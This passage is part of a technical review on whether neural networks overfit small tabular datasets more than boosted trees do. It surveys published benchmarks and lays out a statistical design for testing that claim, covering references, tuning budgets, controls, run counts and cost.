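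The result depended on the optimiser. The group trained networks of 5 to 50 hidden units ten times each with gradient descent and conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses the curvature of the loss and chooses each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but a higher test error, and even its best network size was prone to overfit. A network large enough to fit the wiggly half often overfitted the smooth half. Networks trained by gradient descent usually had smaller weights, which may be why their curves were smoother.

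The same model class therefore overfitted when trained with conjugate gradient but not with gradient descent. The experiment does not show whether this was because of the path conjugate gradient took or because it reached a lower training error. Gradient descent might also have overfitted if it had run long enough to reach the same training error.

Averaging the excess error over all inputs can also hide local overfitting. Suppose stopping training earlier would lower the error by 0.1 on the left half of the input range and raise it by 0.1 on the right half. If new inputs come equally from both halves, the average error doesn't change, so the excess error relative to the earlier epoch is zero even though the network overfits on the left half.

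### Large networks pass near the solutions of smaller ones

To find out why extra hidden units did so little harm, Caruana and colleagues compared what networks of different sizes had learned on the pronunciation task. They saved the best version of each network with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units. They then trained an 800-unit network and, after every epoch, measured the squared difference between its predictions and each saved network's.

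The large network first came closest to the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on, before moving away from them. Stopping its training at the right moment would therefore give a model similar to the best model of a smaller size. The proposed explanation is that the weights start small and take many updates to grow, so training produces simple functions before complicated ones. The linear model in the section on regularisation behaves similarly, because it learns the strongly determined directions first.

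The large network did not reproduce the smaller ones exactly. The squared differences between them were about 200 to 400, compared with a squared error of about 1,600 on the true labels. After taking square roots, the differences between the networks were a third to a half the size of their error on the true labels. The paper reports this comparison for only one task.

### Large networks on 116 small datasets

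Wyner, Olson and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, tested much deeper networks on 116 datasets from the public UCI repository, which covers subjects such as credit scoring, health and ecology. The median dataset has 601 training examples, and the smallest has ten. An earlier comparison of 179 classifiers on data from this repository ranked random forests first but included no networks with many layers.

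Every network had ten hidden layers of 100 units. With 15 input variables, the median for the collection, a network had about 93,000 parameters, or roughly 155 per example for a data set of median size. Each network trained for 200 epochs without any tuning. Most networks classified every training example correctly after a couple of dozen epochs, so most of their training came after they had memorised the data. A second set of networks used dropout, which kept each unit with probability 0.85. The random forests had 500 trees and standard settings.

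The forest beat the plain network on 72 of the 116 datasets, and its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. Its average lead over the network with dropout was 1.5 points. Both leads were statistically significant, but the 0.9-point difference between the two networks was not. Dropout helped most on datasets where the forest was 75% to 85% accurate, many of which probably have noisy labels.

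The 0.9-point difference is better evidence about overfitting than the 2.4-point difference, because it compares a network with a regularised version of itself. This is a small excess error for a network that has memorised its training set. But the group did not try smaller networks, weight decay or early stopping, any of which might have revealed a larger excess. An average over 116 datasets can also hide some on which the plain network overfitted badly.

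A reviewer of *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* thought the forests' lead over the networks was quite large and called it a weak finding that the networks had not collapsed. The objection is fair against the paper's claim that networks perform on a par with forests. The lack of a collapse is more interesting as evidence about overfitting, because the classical argument gives little reason to expect a network with 155 parameters per example to predict well at all.

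Later work on small datasets also suggests that size is not the main obstacle. *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (2020) reports that neural tangent kernels did significantly better than the forests and these networks. A neural tangent kernel predicts as an infinitely wide network would if its weights barely changed during training.

### Splitting a network into sub-networks

Wyner and colleagues suggest that a large network resists overfitting in the same way as a random forest, by averaging many models that make different mistakes. The last step of their network is a weighted sum of the outputs $h_m(x)$ of the 100 units in the final hidden layer, and one can split that sum into $K$ parts:

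$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{100} w_m h_m(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{100} \alpha_{m,k}\, h_m(x)$$

For each unit $m$, the numbers $\alpha_{m,1}, \dots, \alpha_{m,K}$ must add up to $w_m$. Each sub-network $f_k$ must also ignore a random half of the units and classify every training example correctly. These conditions are all linear, so a standard algorithm can search for numbers that satisfy them.

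They first tried this on simulated data with two input variables, each between −1 and 1. Points within 0.3 of the centre always belong to the first category, and points elsewhere belong to it with probability 0.15. A network trained on 400 points fitted them all and was 85% accurate on new ones. They split it into eight sub-networks with accuracies of 79% to 82%, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.6. As a rough guide, averaging eight equally variable predictions with that correlation removes 35% of their variance:

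$$1 - \left(0.6 + \frac{1 - 0.6}{8}\right) = 0.35$$

The reviewer thought that both the network and the forest had badly overfitted this dataset. Both had fitted all the noise, but it is less clear how much this raised their error. The paper gives a noise floor of about 10%, which would put the network's error five points above the floor. The probabilities as printed give a floor of about 14%, because the circle covers only 7% of the square and 15% of the labels outside it are noise. The network's error would then be only about one point above the floor. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which also fits every label, would have an error of about 24% under the same probabilities. Each noisy label caused errors over a much smaller area in the network than it would in the nearest-neighbour classifier.

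The results on real data were mixed. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, the errors of ten sub-networks had a correlation of only about 0.25, and the full network, which combines them, beat the best sub-network on all 25 random splits. On an Australian credit dataset, the best sub-network was about 6% more accurate than the full network on average.

The decomposition shows that some large networks can be written as averages of varied models, but it does not show that this is why they predict well. The reviewer noted that the paper does not test whether networks with less correlated sub-networks generalise better. Wyner and colleagues leave that question to future research, and they could not find such a decomposition for some networks with few layers.

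### From losing to trees to overfitting

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) describes small UCI datasets as particularly difficult for neural networks to generalise on, because boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines consistently beat them there. Comparing the network with a reference version of itself, $f_{\text{ref}}$, splits such a loss into two parts:

$$R(f_{\text{net}}) - R(f_{\text{trees}}) = \underbrace{R(f_{\text{net}}) - R(f_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{excess error}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\text{ref}}) - R(f_{\text{trees}})}_{\text{remaining loss}}$$

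Suppose a network has an error of 12% and boosted trees have an error of 9%. If early stopping would lower the network's error to 9.5%, then overfitting accounts for 2.5 points of the 3-point gap. If no amount of stopping, shrinking or regularising gets the error below 12%, overfitting accounts for none of it. In the UCI experiment, dropout removed 0.9 points of the 2.4-point gap. The remaining 1.5 points may come from underfitting, poor tuning, an unsuitable inductive bias (the kinds of function that a training procedure favours), or overfitting that dropout did not prevent.

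People make the same inference about trees. Wyner and colleagues' neural network was 90.3% accurate on a UCI dataset called monks-2. Their random forest was only 62.9% accurate, worse than the 65.0% from always choosing the more common category, and they concluded that it had completely overfitted. But the labels depend on how many of six attributes take a certain value, and the forest may have failed mostly because trees that split on one attribute at a time are badly suited to counting.

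### Why networks lost on tabular data

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared four kinds of neural network with three tree-based methods on 45 datasets and investigated why their performance differed. The tree-based methods performed better at every tuning budget. The networks used early stopping and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so training for too long is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

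The group then altered the datasets to see what changed the gap. These experiments cover only classification with numerical inputs.

| Change to the data | Effect | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the training labels | trees got much worse, networks hardly changed | networks were missing irregular patterns |
| Remove uninformative inputs | the gap between trees and a residual network narrowed | networks were using irrelevant inputs |
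| Add random inputs | the gap widened | the same |
| Rotate the inputs at random | networks overtook trees | trees benefit from the original columns |

The smoothing experiment is the best evidence against overfitting as the main cause of the networks' worse performance. It replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples, which removes both noise and fine detail. If the networks had performed worse because they fitted noise, smoothing should have helped them, but it showed no benefit. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, however, because the loss of real detail may have cancelled the gain from removing noise.

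In one example, using two input variables from a dataset about electricity prices, a random forest fitted its training data perfectly yet predicted new data more accurately than a perceptron (85% versus 80%). The forest had learned irregular changes over time that the perceptron missed.

The experiments with uninformative inputs are more favourable to the overfitting explanation, because a network that gives weight to an irrelevant input is using a chance relationship in the training data. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect this to the rotation result. Rotating the inputs before training, which mixes columns such as age and weight, does not change the predictions of a perceptron or a residual network. Such a method has to discover which directions matter, and in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. This is a kind of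 overfitting, but it comes from how the network treats its inputs, so making the network smaller would not remove the cause.

A wider search over regularisers, like that of Kadra and coauthors, might have closed more of the gap. The group also did not report how much using a smaller network could have reduced the test error in each case.

### Does the gap close with more data?

If networks do worse than tree-based models because they overfit, they should catch up as the training set grows. Grinsztajn and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 examples on the 14 tasks that had enough data, and the gap narrowed in most cases. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (2021) studied samples of at most 10,000. It found that forests were better on small samples, even for images and sounds, but that networks were better on larger samples of those data.

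McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, found the opposite trend across 176 datasets, where boosted trees did comparatively better on the larger ones. They tried up to 30 configurations of each method. The table gives average ranks among 19 methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Average rank, 98 datasets | Average rank, 57 smallest datasets |
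|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained network | 5.89 | 4.88 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| Residual network | 7.65 | 6.75 |
| LightGBM, another version of boosted trees | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| Simple perceptron | 12.00 | 11.49 |

The 57 smallest datasets have at most 1,250 examples each. On these, the residual network ranked above XGBoost and LightGBM, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks lose mainly because they overfit small datasets. But datasets of different sizes also differ in other ways, and a method's rank can improve because other methods got worse. Increasing the size of the same dataset, as Grinsztajn's group did, is a better test, though they used only 14 tasks. Even then, a narrowing gap could mean that the networks overfitted less or learned more of the irregular patterns they had been missing.

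McElfresh and colleagues also found that boosted trees had their biggest advantage over neural networks on datasets with skewed or heavy-tailed inputs. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost mattered more than the choice between neural networks and boosted trees. Both results point to causes of poor performance other than overfitting.

### Networks catch up

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that tests 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, which the researchers selected by hand from 1,053. Only 12 of the datasets used by Grinsztajn's group and 13 of those used by McElfresh's met their criteria. For most models, they tried one default configuration and 200 random ones, and chose between them by eight-fold cross-validation. The two earlier benchmarks used a single validation split, which Erickson and colleagues found makes every model look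 much worse than it could be.

With ordinary tuning, CatBoost ranked first on the benchmark. When several configurations of each model were averaged, networks were the strongest on average, and two of them, TabM and a perceptron design called RealMLP, overtook CatBoost. The gain from averaging suggests that part of a single network's error was variance. Some of that variance may come from fitted noise and some from random initial weights, but the benchmark does not separate them. LightGBM also gained enough from averaging to pass CatBoost, so the effect is not limited to networks.

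By June 2026, networks had a clear lead on the 36 small datasets in the benchmark, according to a copy of its leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. RealMLP had an Elo rating of 1,483 and LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, had 1,389, so RealMLP would be expected to win about 63% of comparisons with LightGBM. The pretrained network TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1,642 and would be expected to win about 81%.

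These results don't show that trees overfit small datasets more than networks do, just as networks' earlier losses to trees didn't show that networks overfit them. TabPFN is also a special case because its developers pretrained it on many artificial datasets. It takes a new training set as part of its input and can make predictions without adjusting its weights. Its success shows that a large network can predict well from little data, but not what happens when someone trains a large network on that data from scratch.

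TabArena contains one hint of overfitting by model class. When Erickson and colleagues combined all the models into one ensemble, the models with the largest weights did not always perform best individually. They think the procedure favoured models that overfit the validation data, such as the neural networks RealMLP and ModernNCA. This overfitting happens during selection, and Schneider and colleagues also found it in boosted trees.

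### What the studies leave unmeasured

| Study | Training examples | Label noise | Tuning | Network sizes | Compared with | Notion measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, teacher task | 200–20,000 | none | none | 221–1,101 parameters | smaller networks | excess error |
| Caruana and colleagues | 100–1,000 | in some problems, not varied | best epoch, at least once chosen on test data | 2–800 hidden units | smaller networks, earlier epochs, another optimiser | excess error |
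| Wyner and colleagues | median 601 | real, amount unknown | none | one design | forests, dropout | fitted noise, some excess error |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | up to 10,000, some 50,000 | real, amount unknown | about 400 configurations | chosen by tuning | trees | difference between classes |
| McElfresh and colleagues | datasets of 32 to about 1 million | real, amount unknown | up to 30 configurations | mostly chosen by tuning | trees, simpler models | difference between classes |
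| Erickson and colleagues | about 500–250,000 | real, amount unknown | up to 201 configurations | mostly chosen by tuning | trees, pretrained networks | difference between classes |

The two studies that varied network size most carefully did not tune regularisation separately for each size. The benchmarks with the most thorough tuning did not report excess error by network size. None of the six studies added known amounts of label noise to real tabular data, so they can't show whether trees' advantage over networks grows with label noise.

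The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies tested whether networks are *especially* prone to overfit. Testing this requires measuring how much more error both networks and trees make than less closely fitted versions of themselves, and none of the studies measured this for trees. Erickson and colleagues did save their models' validation and test predictions, which others could use to compare how much tuning inflates the scores of each class. Finding out how much of each model's test error was avoidable would also require the errors of suitable reference models, such as the same network stopped earlier or the same boosted trees after fewer rounds.

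## What a benchmark study must contain to support the claim

Suppose a team wants to test whether multilayer perceptrons are especially prone to overfitting tabular data, with boosted trees as the main comparison. The team must deliberately fix or vary each part of the claim, from the training procedure to the range of datasets, because anything left to chance could also explain the result.

### Excess error and its reference

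The main result should be the excess error over a reference that the team names before the first run. The team should also state the smallest excess that would matter, such as 0.5 percentage points. A perceptron needs two references, the same network stopped at the epoch with the lowest validation error and a smaller network tuned just as carefully. For boosted trees, the references are the same model after fewer rounds and a tuned model with fewer leaves per tree. The study should also report the generalisation gap as a diagnostic, but the gap alone is not enough to show overfitting because an accurate network can have a large one. Losing to boosted trees is not enough either, since the cause may be an unsuitable inductive bias.

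The team has to record every model's training error, because the reference model must fit the training data less closely than the model said to overfit. If a wide network does worse than a narrow one on both training and test data, the wide network is underfitting because the optimiser has failed to fit it to the training data.

Choosing the reference by its test error would make noise look like excess error. Suppose networks of six widths are equally good, and each measured test error has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The lowest of the six measurements will be about 0.44 points too low on average, so a typical width will seem to overfit by almost the 0.5 points that matter. The team should choose the reference on validation data and use the test data only to measure its error.

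### What to vary

A benchmark study should increase model size along one axis at a time, such as width at a fixed depth for perceptrons, or leaves per tree at a fixed learning rate and number of rounds for boosted trees. In the boosting experiment that Curth and colleagues criticised, averaging separate models lowered the error, but someone who saw only the total parameter count could conclude that boosted models stop overfitting once they are large enough.

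The model sizes should lie on both sides of the interpolation threshold, with at least one close to it, so that the results show both the peak in test error and the curve on either side. Researchers can locate the threshold from the training errors in a short pilot study.

Researchers need to vary sample size and label noise independently. They can draw samples of several sizes from the same dataset, replace a known share of the labels with wrong ones, and test every sample size at every noise level. If they instead compared naturally small datasets with large ones, and the small ones also had noisier labels, they might blame small sample size for harm caused by noise.

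Training sets should be drawn without replacement, which keeps the sample size and the noise level at their stated values. Many variance studies draw with replacement, but a sample of $n$ examples drawn that way contains only about 63% distinct examples, and a single wrong label can appear several times. The validation data should also contain wrong labels. With clean validation labels, early stopping would work better than it could in practice, and the networks themselves would seem to resist noise.

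Test labels can stay clean, which makes the measurements more precise, but the study then has to say so. With two categories and a share $q$ of labels flipped at random,

$$\text{error on noisy labels} = q + (1-2q) \times \text{error on clean labels}$$

At $q = 0.2$, an excess error of 2 points on clean labels is therefore 1.2 points on noisy ones.

The study also needs at least two optimisers, because Caruana and colleagues showed that the same perceptrons can overfit with one optimiser but not with another. The team can compare stopping rules with almost no extra computation by training each network for a long time, saving its predictions at regular intervals, and applying every rule afterwards. The same method works for rounds of boosting.

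### Tuning budgets and the test set

Each model class should get the same number of configurations at every size, and the search should include the regularisers. Otherwise the study may blame the class for some harm caused by its default settings. The study should also repeat the comparison at more than one tuning budget, because the result can change with the budget. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) shows that the optimiser most likely to give the best result depends on how many models one can train. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) therefore compares optimisers at four budgets, starting from a single run.

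A tuning budget may be too small for comparing algorithms even if scores have begun to level off. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and uses 200 configurations for each algorithm and dataset. On its continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the budget after scores had begun to level off.

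If the team tunes by random search, it can get results for smaller budgets without further training. From 30 recorded configurations, it can repeatedly draw ten at random, select the one with the lowest validation error and look up its test error.

One objection is that equal budgets are unfair when the search spaces differ. Thirty trials thoroughly cover the space of a regularised linear model with one hyperparameter, but they barely sample that of a perceptron, which may have a dozen. The results also depend on the range searched for each hyperparameter. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes two search spaces for AdamW, a common optimiser, one of which lies entirely inside the other. With unlimited trials the broad space could not do worse, but with 20 trials the narrow one did markedly better on every task. The number of hyperparameters is also partly a choice,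 since one can tune the learning rate of the optimiser Adam alone or with three of its other settings.

The objection is correct, and no rule for setting budgets fully resolves it. The team can limit the problem by choosing the search spaces on separate datasets, publishing them, and reporting computing time alongside the number of trials. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for models of satellite and other geographic data, has written rules of this kind. Submitters may run at most 16 trials per dataset, may select a configuration only on the validation set, and are asked to rerun the chosen configuration five times. Reviewers may also flag a submission whose search spaces are too customised.

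Measuring excess error also helps, because it compares each class with itself inside one search space. But if that space lacks strong weight decay, the study won't show how much better a well-regularised version of the same network would do, and large networks can look worse than small ones, as they did in Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments. The tuning budget is unlikely to explain a result that holds at 10, 30 and 100 trials. If the result reverses, the conclusion has to specify the budget.

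No step before the final measurement, including data preparation, may use the test set. For example, if the team fills in missing values with an average, it must compute that average from the training data alone, as Sauer and colleagues explain. Oversampling, which repeats examples of a rare category, is especially dangerous in a study of overfitting. If the team oversamples before splitting the data, copies of the same example end up in both the training and test sets. A model that memorised the training copies would then get the test copies right, so memorising would look harmless.

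### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a case where overfitting is certain to occur. If a study fails to detect overfitting there, finding none elsewhere is not evidence that none occurred. Fregonara and colleagues ran such a check before they measured the effect of tuning on the test set. Tuning on the test set showed an advantage with at most three configurations on four of their datasets and with around 15 on CIFAR-10, so their budget of 30 configurations was large enough to reveal it.

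The control should be about as small as the smallest effect of interest, since almost any study would detect a disaster. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier makes this easy to arrange. On dense artificial data with a share $q$ of the labels flipped, its excess error over a vote among many neighbours is about

$$2q(1-q) - q = q(1-2q)$$

Flipping 0.5% of the labels produces an excess of 0.495 points. If the planned analysis can't detect that excess, it couldn't detect one of the same size in networks either. A second positive control should be a network trained on a small sample with many wrong labels, far past the point of lowest validation error. This checks that the saved predictions and the choice of reference work as intended.

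A negative control is a case where the study should find no overfitting. The nearest-neighbour comparison is such a case if the team flips no labels. Clean labels do not guarantee this in general, because Trefethen's polynomial overfitted noiseless data. If the measured excess error in the control is clearly above zero, some step in the analysis is creating it, perhaps the choice of reference.

Artificial data with a known noise floor can also expose leaks of test labels. If the team flips 10% of all labels, including those in the test set, no model can have a population error below 10%. A test error of 9% on 10,000 examples would be more than three standard errors below the floor, so information about the test labels must have reached the model. On real data, where nobody knows the floor, the same leak would look like good generalisation.

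### How many runs the study needs

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each random element of training changes a result. The experiments varied one element 200 times while holding the others fixed, on five tasks. How the data were split into training and test examples mattered most. Random initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the order of the examples and repeating the hyperparameter search each produced about as much as the initial weights. A study that only changes the initial weights on one fixed split therefore omits the largest source of variation, and its result may reflect a lucky split rather than a property of the model class.

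Pairing removes much of this variation. The team gives both models the same split and the same wrong labels, then analyses the difference between their errors:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1.58 points across splits. If both models are tested on the same splits and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 1.0 points. It would be 2.24 points if each model were tested on its own independent splits.

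The number of paired runs needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the differences. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 1.0}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 31.4$$

so a difference of 0.5 points takes 32 runs. (An exact calculation, which allows for having to estimate $s$, gives 34.) Without pairing, the team would need 157 runs per class. Detecting 0.25 points would take 126 paired runs. Bouthillier and colleagues reach a similar figure by another route. They recommend 29 runs to detect that one method beats another at least 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of missing it.

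Many studies use far fewer random seeds. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a comparison with five seeds found no significant difference between a new method and its rivals. A simulation later showed that five seeds gave only a 33% chance of detecting a difference when a rival's worst-case error was one and a half times the new method's. The chance rose to 69% with ten seeds and 84% with fifteen. When the comparison used fifteen seeds, the difference was clear against every rival.

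The team won't know $s$ in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that using the pilot estimate directly tends to make the main study too small, and that using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance works better. If ten pilot runs give $s = 1.0$, the 80% upper bound on the variance is 1.67, which raises the requirement from 32 runs to 53.

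The opposite claim, that networks do not overfit, needs its own test, because a difference may fail to reach significance only because the study was small. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance and call the excess error negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Knopov and Shvai examined a comparison of two training methods whose scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006. With two runs per method, the study had about a 3% chance of confirming that the methods were equal to within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. For the perceptrons, a margin of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.0 would require 35 paired runs.

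All these counts assume independent runs, and repeated splits of one dataset are not independent, because they reuse the same examples. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, quote an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio for the variance of an average over $K$ random splits. In terms of the scatter $s$ between splits and the share $t$ of the data used for testing, it comes to

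$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

With 32 splits, $t = 0.2$ and $s = 1.0$, the standard error is 0.53 points instead of 0.18, and the chance of detecting a half-point difference drops from 80% to about 15%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. In one of their real-data experiments, Eve and colleagues found that using 20 splits reduced the noise from a limited test set as much as making the test set about 11 times larger would, whereas the approximation implies a factor of about four. Extra splits therefore help, but the results still come from only one dataset.

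### Datasets as the unit of evidence

For a claim about many datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets, as Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out. Repeated splits only make the estimate for each dataset more reliable. *Time for a change* (2016) describes the usual procedure: average the differences within each dataset, then test those averages, one per dataset. With $N$ datasets and $k$ independent runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

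$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_D^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the true difference between datasets and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within one. If $\sigma_D^2 = 0.9$, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $k = 10$, doubling the runs lowers the variance by 5%, while doubling the datasets halves it.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. It ranks the differences by size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones, so one dataset with a very large difference can't determine the result. A simpler test counts wins, and with 20 datasets it requires 15 wins for significance. If perceptrons overfitted on 14 of 20 datasets, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval would run from 46% to 88%, too wide to establish that they "usually" overfit. Demšar also warns against counting only the datasets where the difference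 is significant by itself. A method that won on all 1,000 datasets by margins too small to be significant individually would score zero, despite overwhelming evidence in its favour.

With three or more model classes, researchers often compare average ranks. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows, with seven classifiers on 54 datasets, that whether two classifiers are judged different can depend on which others are in the comparison. Adding a weak method to the benchmark could therefore change whether perceptrons and boosted trees count as different. Testing the two only against each other avoids this problem. The team should also name its main comparison beforehand. Three classes at six sizes, four sample sizes and three noise levels make 216 combinations, and testing each separately at the 5% level would produce about 11 false positives even if no model overfitted.

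A mixed-effects model can analyse all the runs together. As *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) explains, such a model has fixed effects for factors that a study covers exhaustively and random effects for those it samples from a larger population. Here the classes, sizes, sample sizes and noise levels are fixed, and the datasets are random:

$$E = \beta_{\text{class, size, sample, noise}} + u_{\text{dataset}} + v_{\text{dataset, class}} + \epsilon$$

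The term $u$ allows some datasets to cause more excess error in every class, and $v$ allows the difference between classes to vary across datasets. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) applies similar models to tuning results and finds that the budget should enter as an interaction, meaning its effect may differ between algorithms.

Leaving out $v$ would make the result look far too certain. Twenty datasets with 72 combinations and ten splits each give 14,400 paired differences. If the true difference varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the standard error of its average is at least 0.22 points, but treating the 14,400 differences as independent would give about 0.01. The regressions of Schneider and colleagues allowed for overall differences between datasets but had no term like $v$, which is one reason their standard errors are so small. Size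 should enter the model as six separate categories, because a straight line fitted through a peak could have a slope near zero, which would suggest that size makes no difference.

The mixed model also helps test the "usually" in the claim. If the true excess error were zero on every dataset and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5 points, about 16% of the datasets would still appear to exceed the 0.5-point limit by chance. The model separates this noise from real differences between datasets.

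### Which datasets

The researchers should choose datasets by a rule stated in advance, such as a random draw from all datasets in a public repository that meet certain criteria. Otherwise, they could fill the study with datasets on which networks are already known to fail.

No finite set of datasets represents data in general, and running more models does not change that. Knopov and Shvai treat the choice of benchmark as a separate level of uncertainty, which neither more runs nor new examples from the same source can reduce. "Data in general" probably has no definite meaning here. If every possible labelling of the inputs were equally likely, new labels would be coin tosses, every classifier would be wrong half the time, and no model class could have excess error. A claim about overfitting therefore has to name a range of datasets, and a random sample of datasets from that range supports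 a conclusion about the range.

The selection rule can also introduce bias. The team needs datasets with at least 20,000 rows to draw samples of up to 16,000 examples and have enough left for testing. Yet Eve and colleagues report that over half of the most-used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000. The study's small samples would all come from large datasets, which may differ from naturally small ones, such as the records of one hospital. Adding some naturally small datasets at their full size would partly check for this bias.

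### What the full design costs

Suppose the third class is regularised linear regression on random features, whose double-descent curve theorists can calculate. A design with every combination needs this many fits:

$$\underbrace{20}_{\text{datasets}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{classes}} \times \underbrace{6}_{\text{sizes}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{sample sizes}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{noise levels}} \times \underbrace{30}_{\text{configurations}} \times \underbrace{10}_{\text{splits}} = 1{,}296{,}000$$

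A second optimiser for the perceptrons would add another 432,000 training runs. The 36,000 networks that Fregonara and colleagues trained took about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 13 minutes each. At that rate the design would take 288,000 GPU-hours, which is 33 years on one processor or four months on a hundred. Small models for tabular data train much faster. The tuning runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed contain 7.2 million scored configurations, counting each performance metric separately, so a study of this size is feasible for such data.

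The team can reduce the cost in several ways. The table shows each cut on its own.

| Cut | Fits left | What the study gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on one split and reuse the settings on all ten | 172,800 | variation due to tuning, and a good estimate of overtuning |
| Vary sample size at one noise level only, and noise at one sample size only | 648,000 | whether noise does more harm when data is scarce |
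| Three sizes instead of six | 648,000 | a good chance of seeing a peak near the threshold |
| Ten configurations instead of 30 | 432,000 | the ability to tell lasting harm from a search that was too short |
| Five splits instead of ten | 648,000 | some precision on each dataset |
| Ten datasets instead of 20 | 648,000 | generality, and the ability to detect differences below about 0.9 points |

Tuning once makes the best use of compute. For $k$ splits and $T$ configurations, it takes $k + T$ fits instead of $k \times T$, here 40 instead of 300. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 splits took 21 hours this way and 1,070 hours with a new search for every split. However, the random error of the single search affects every split, so the splits' errors are correlated and adding splits helps less. Depending on the task, their 100 splits were as informative as 2 to 100 fully independent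 ones, provided they also varied all other sources of randomness. This loss matters less in a study of many datasets, because each dataset has its own search and the random errors of the searches average out.

Cutting datasets is the worst choice. Even 20 are too few if the difference between model classes varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, since the power formula then gives only a 61% chance of detecting a half-point difference. It would be better to make the first two cuts in the table and use some of the saved fits for more datasets. With 32 datasets, the study would need 138,240 fits, about a tenth of the original number, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. But it could no longer show whether noise and small samples do more harm together than separately.

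### From results to conclusions

The same study can produce many patterns of results, and most of them support something weaker than "neural networks are prone to overfit".

| Result | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|
| Excess error at default settings that disappears after tuning | The default pipeline overfits. The class need not. |
| Excess error that shrinks steadily as the budget grows | The class needs more tuning than it received, and any claim must name the budget. |
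| Excess error that survives tuning at every budget, on most datasets | The class is prone to overfit at these sizes, sample sizes and noise levels. |
| The same, and clearly larger than in boosted trees | The class is especially prone, compared with boosted trees. |
| Excess error only near the interpolation threshold | Networks of about that size are prone to overfit. Larger ones are not. |
| Excess error only with wrong labels added | The class is prone to overfit noisy labels. |
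| Excess error with one optimiser only | That training pipeline overfits. |
| A large gap but no excess error | The network memorises its training data at no measurable cost compared with the references tried. |
| Higher error than boosted trees but no excess error | Networks lose for some reason other than overfitting, or the references were poor. |
| Higher training error and higher test error in larger networks | The optimiser fails to fit the larger networks. |
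| No significant excess error, with a missed positive control | Nothing. |
| Excess error within the margin, with a detected positive control | The class is not prone to overfit by more than the margin under these conditions. |

Several rows can apply at once. Suppose that perceptrons have an average excess error of 2.1 points at default settings and 0.3 after tuning, while boosted trees have 0.8 and 0.3, and that the 90% confidence interval for the difference after tuning runs from −0.3 to 0.3. The team could say that perceptrons overfit more than boosted trees at default settings, and that the two classes are equivalent to within half a point after tuning. It would have to add "at default settings" to any claim that perceptrons are especially prone to overfit.
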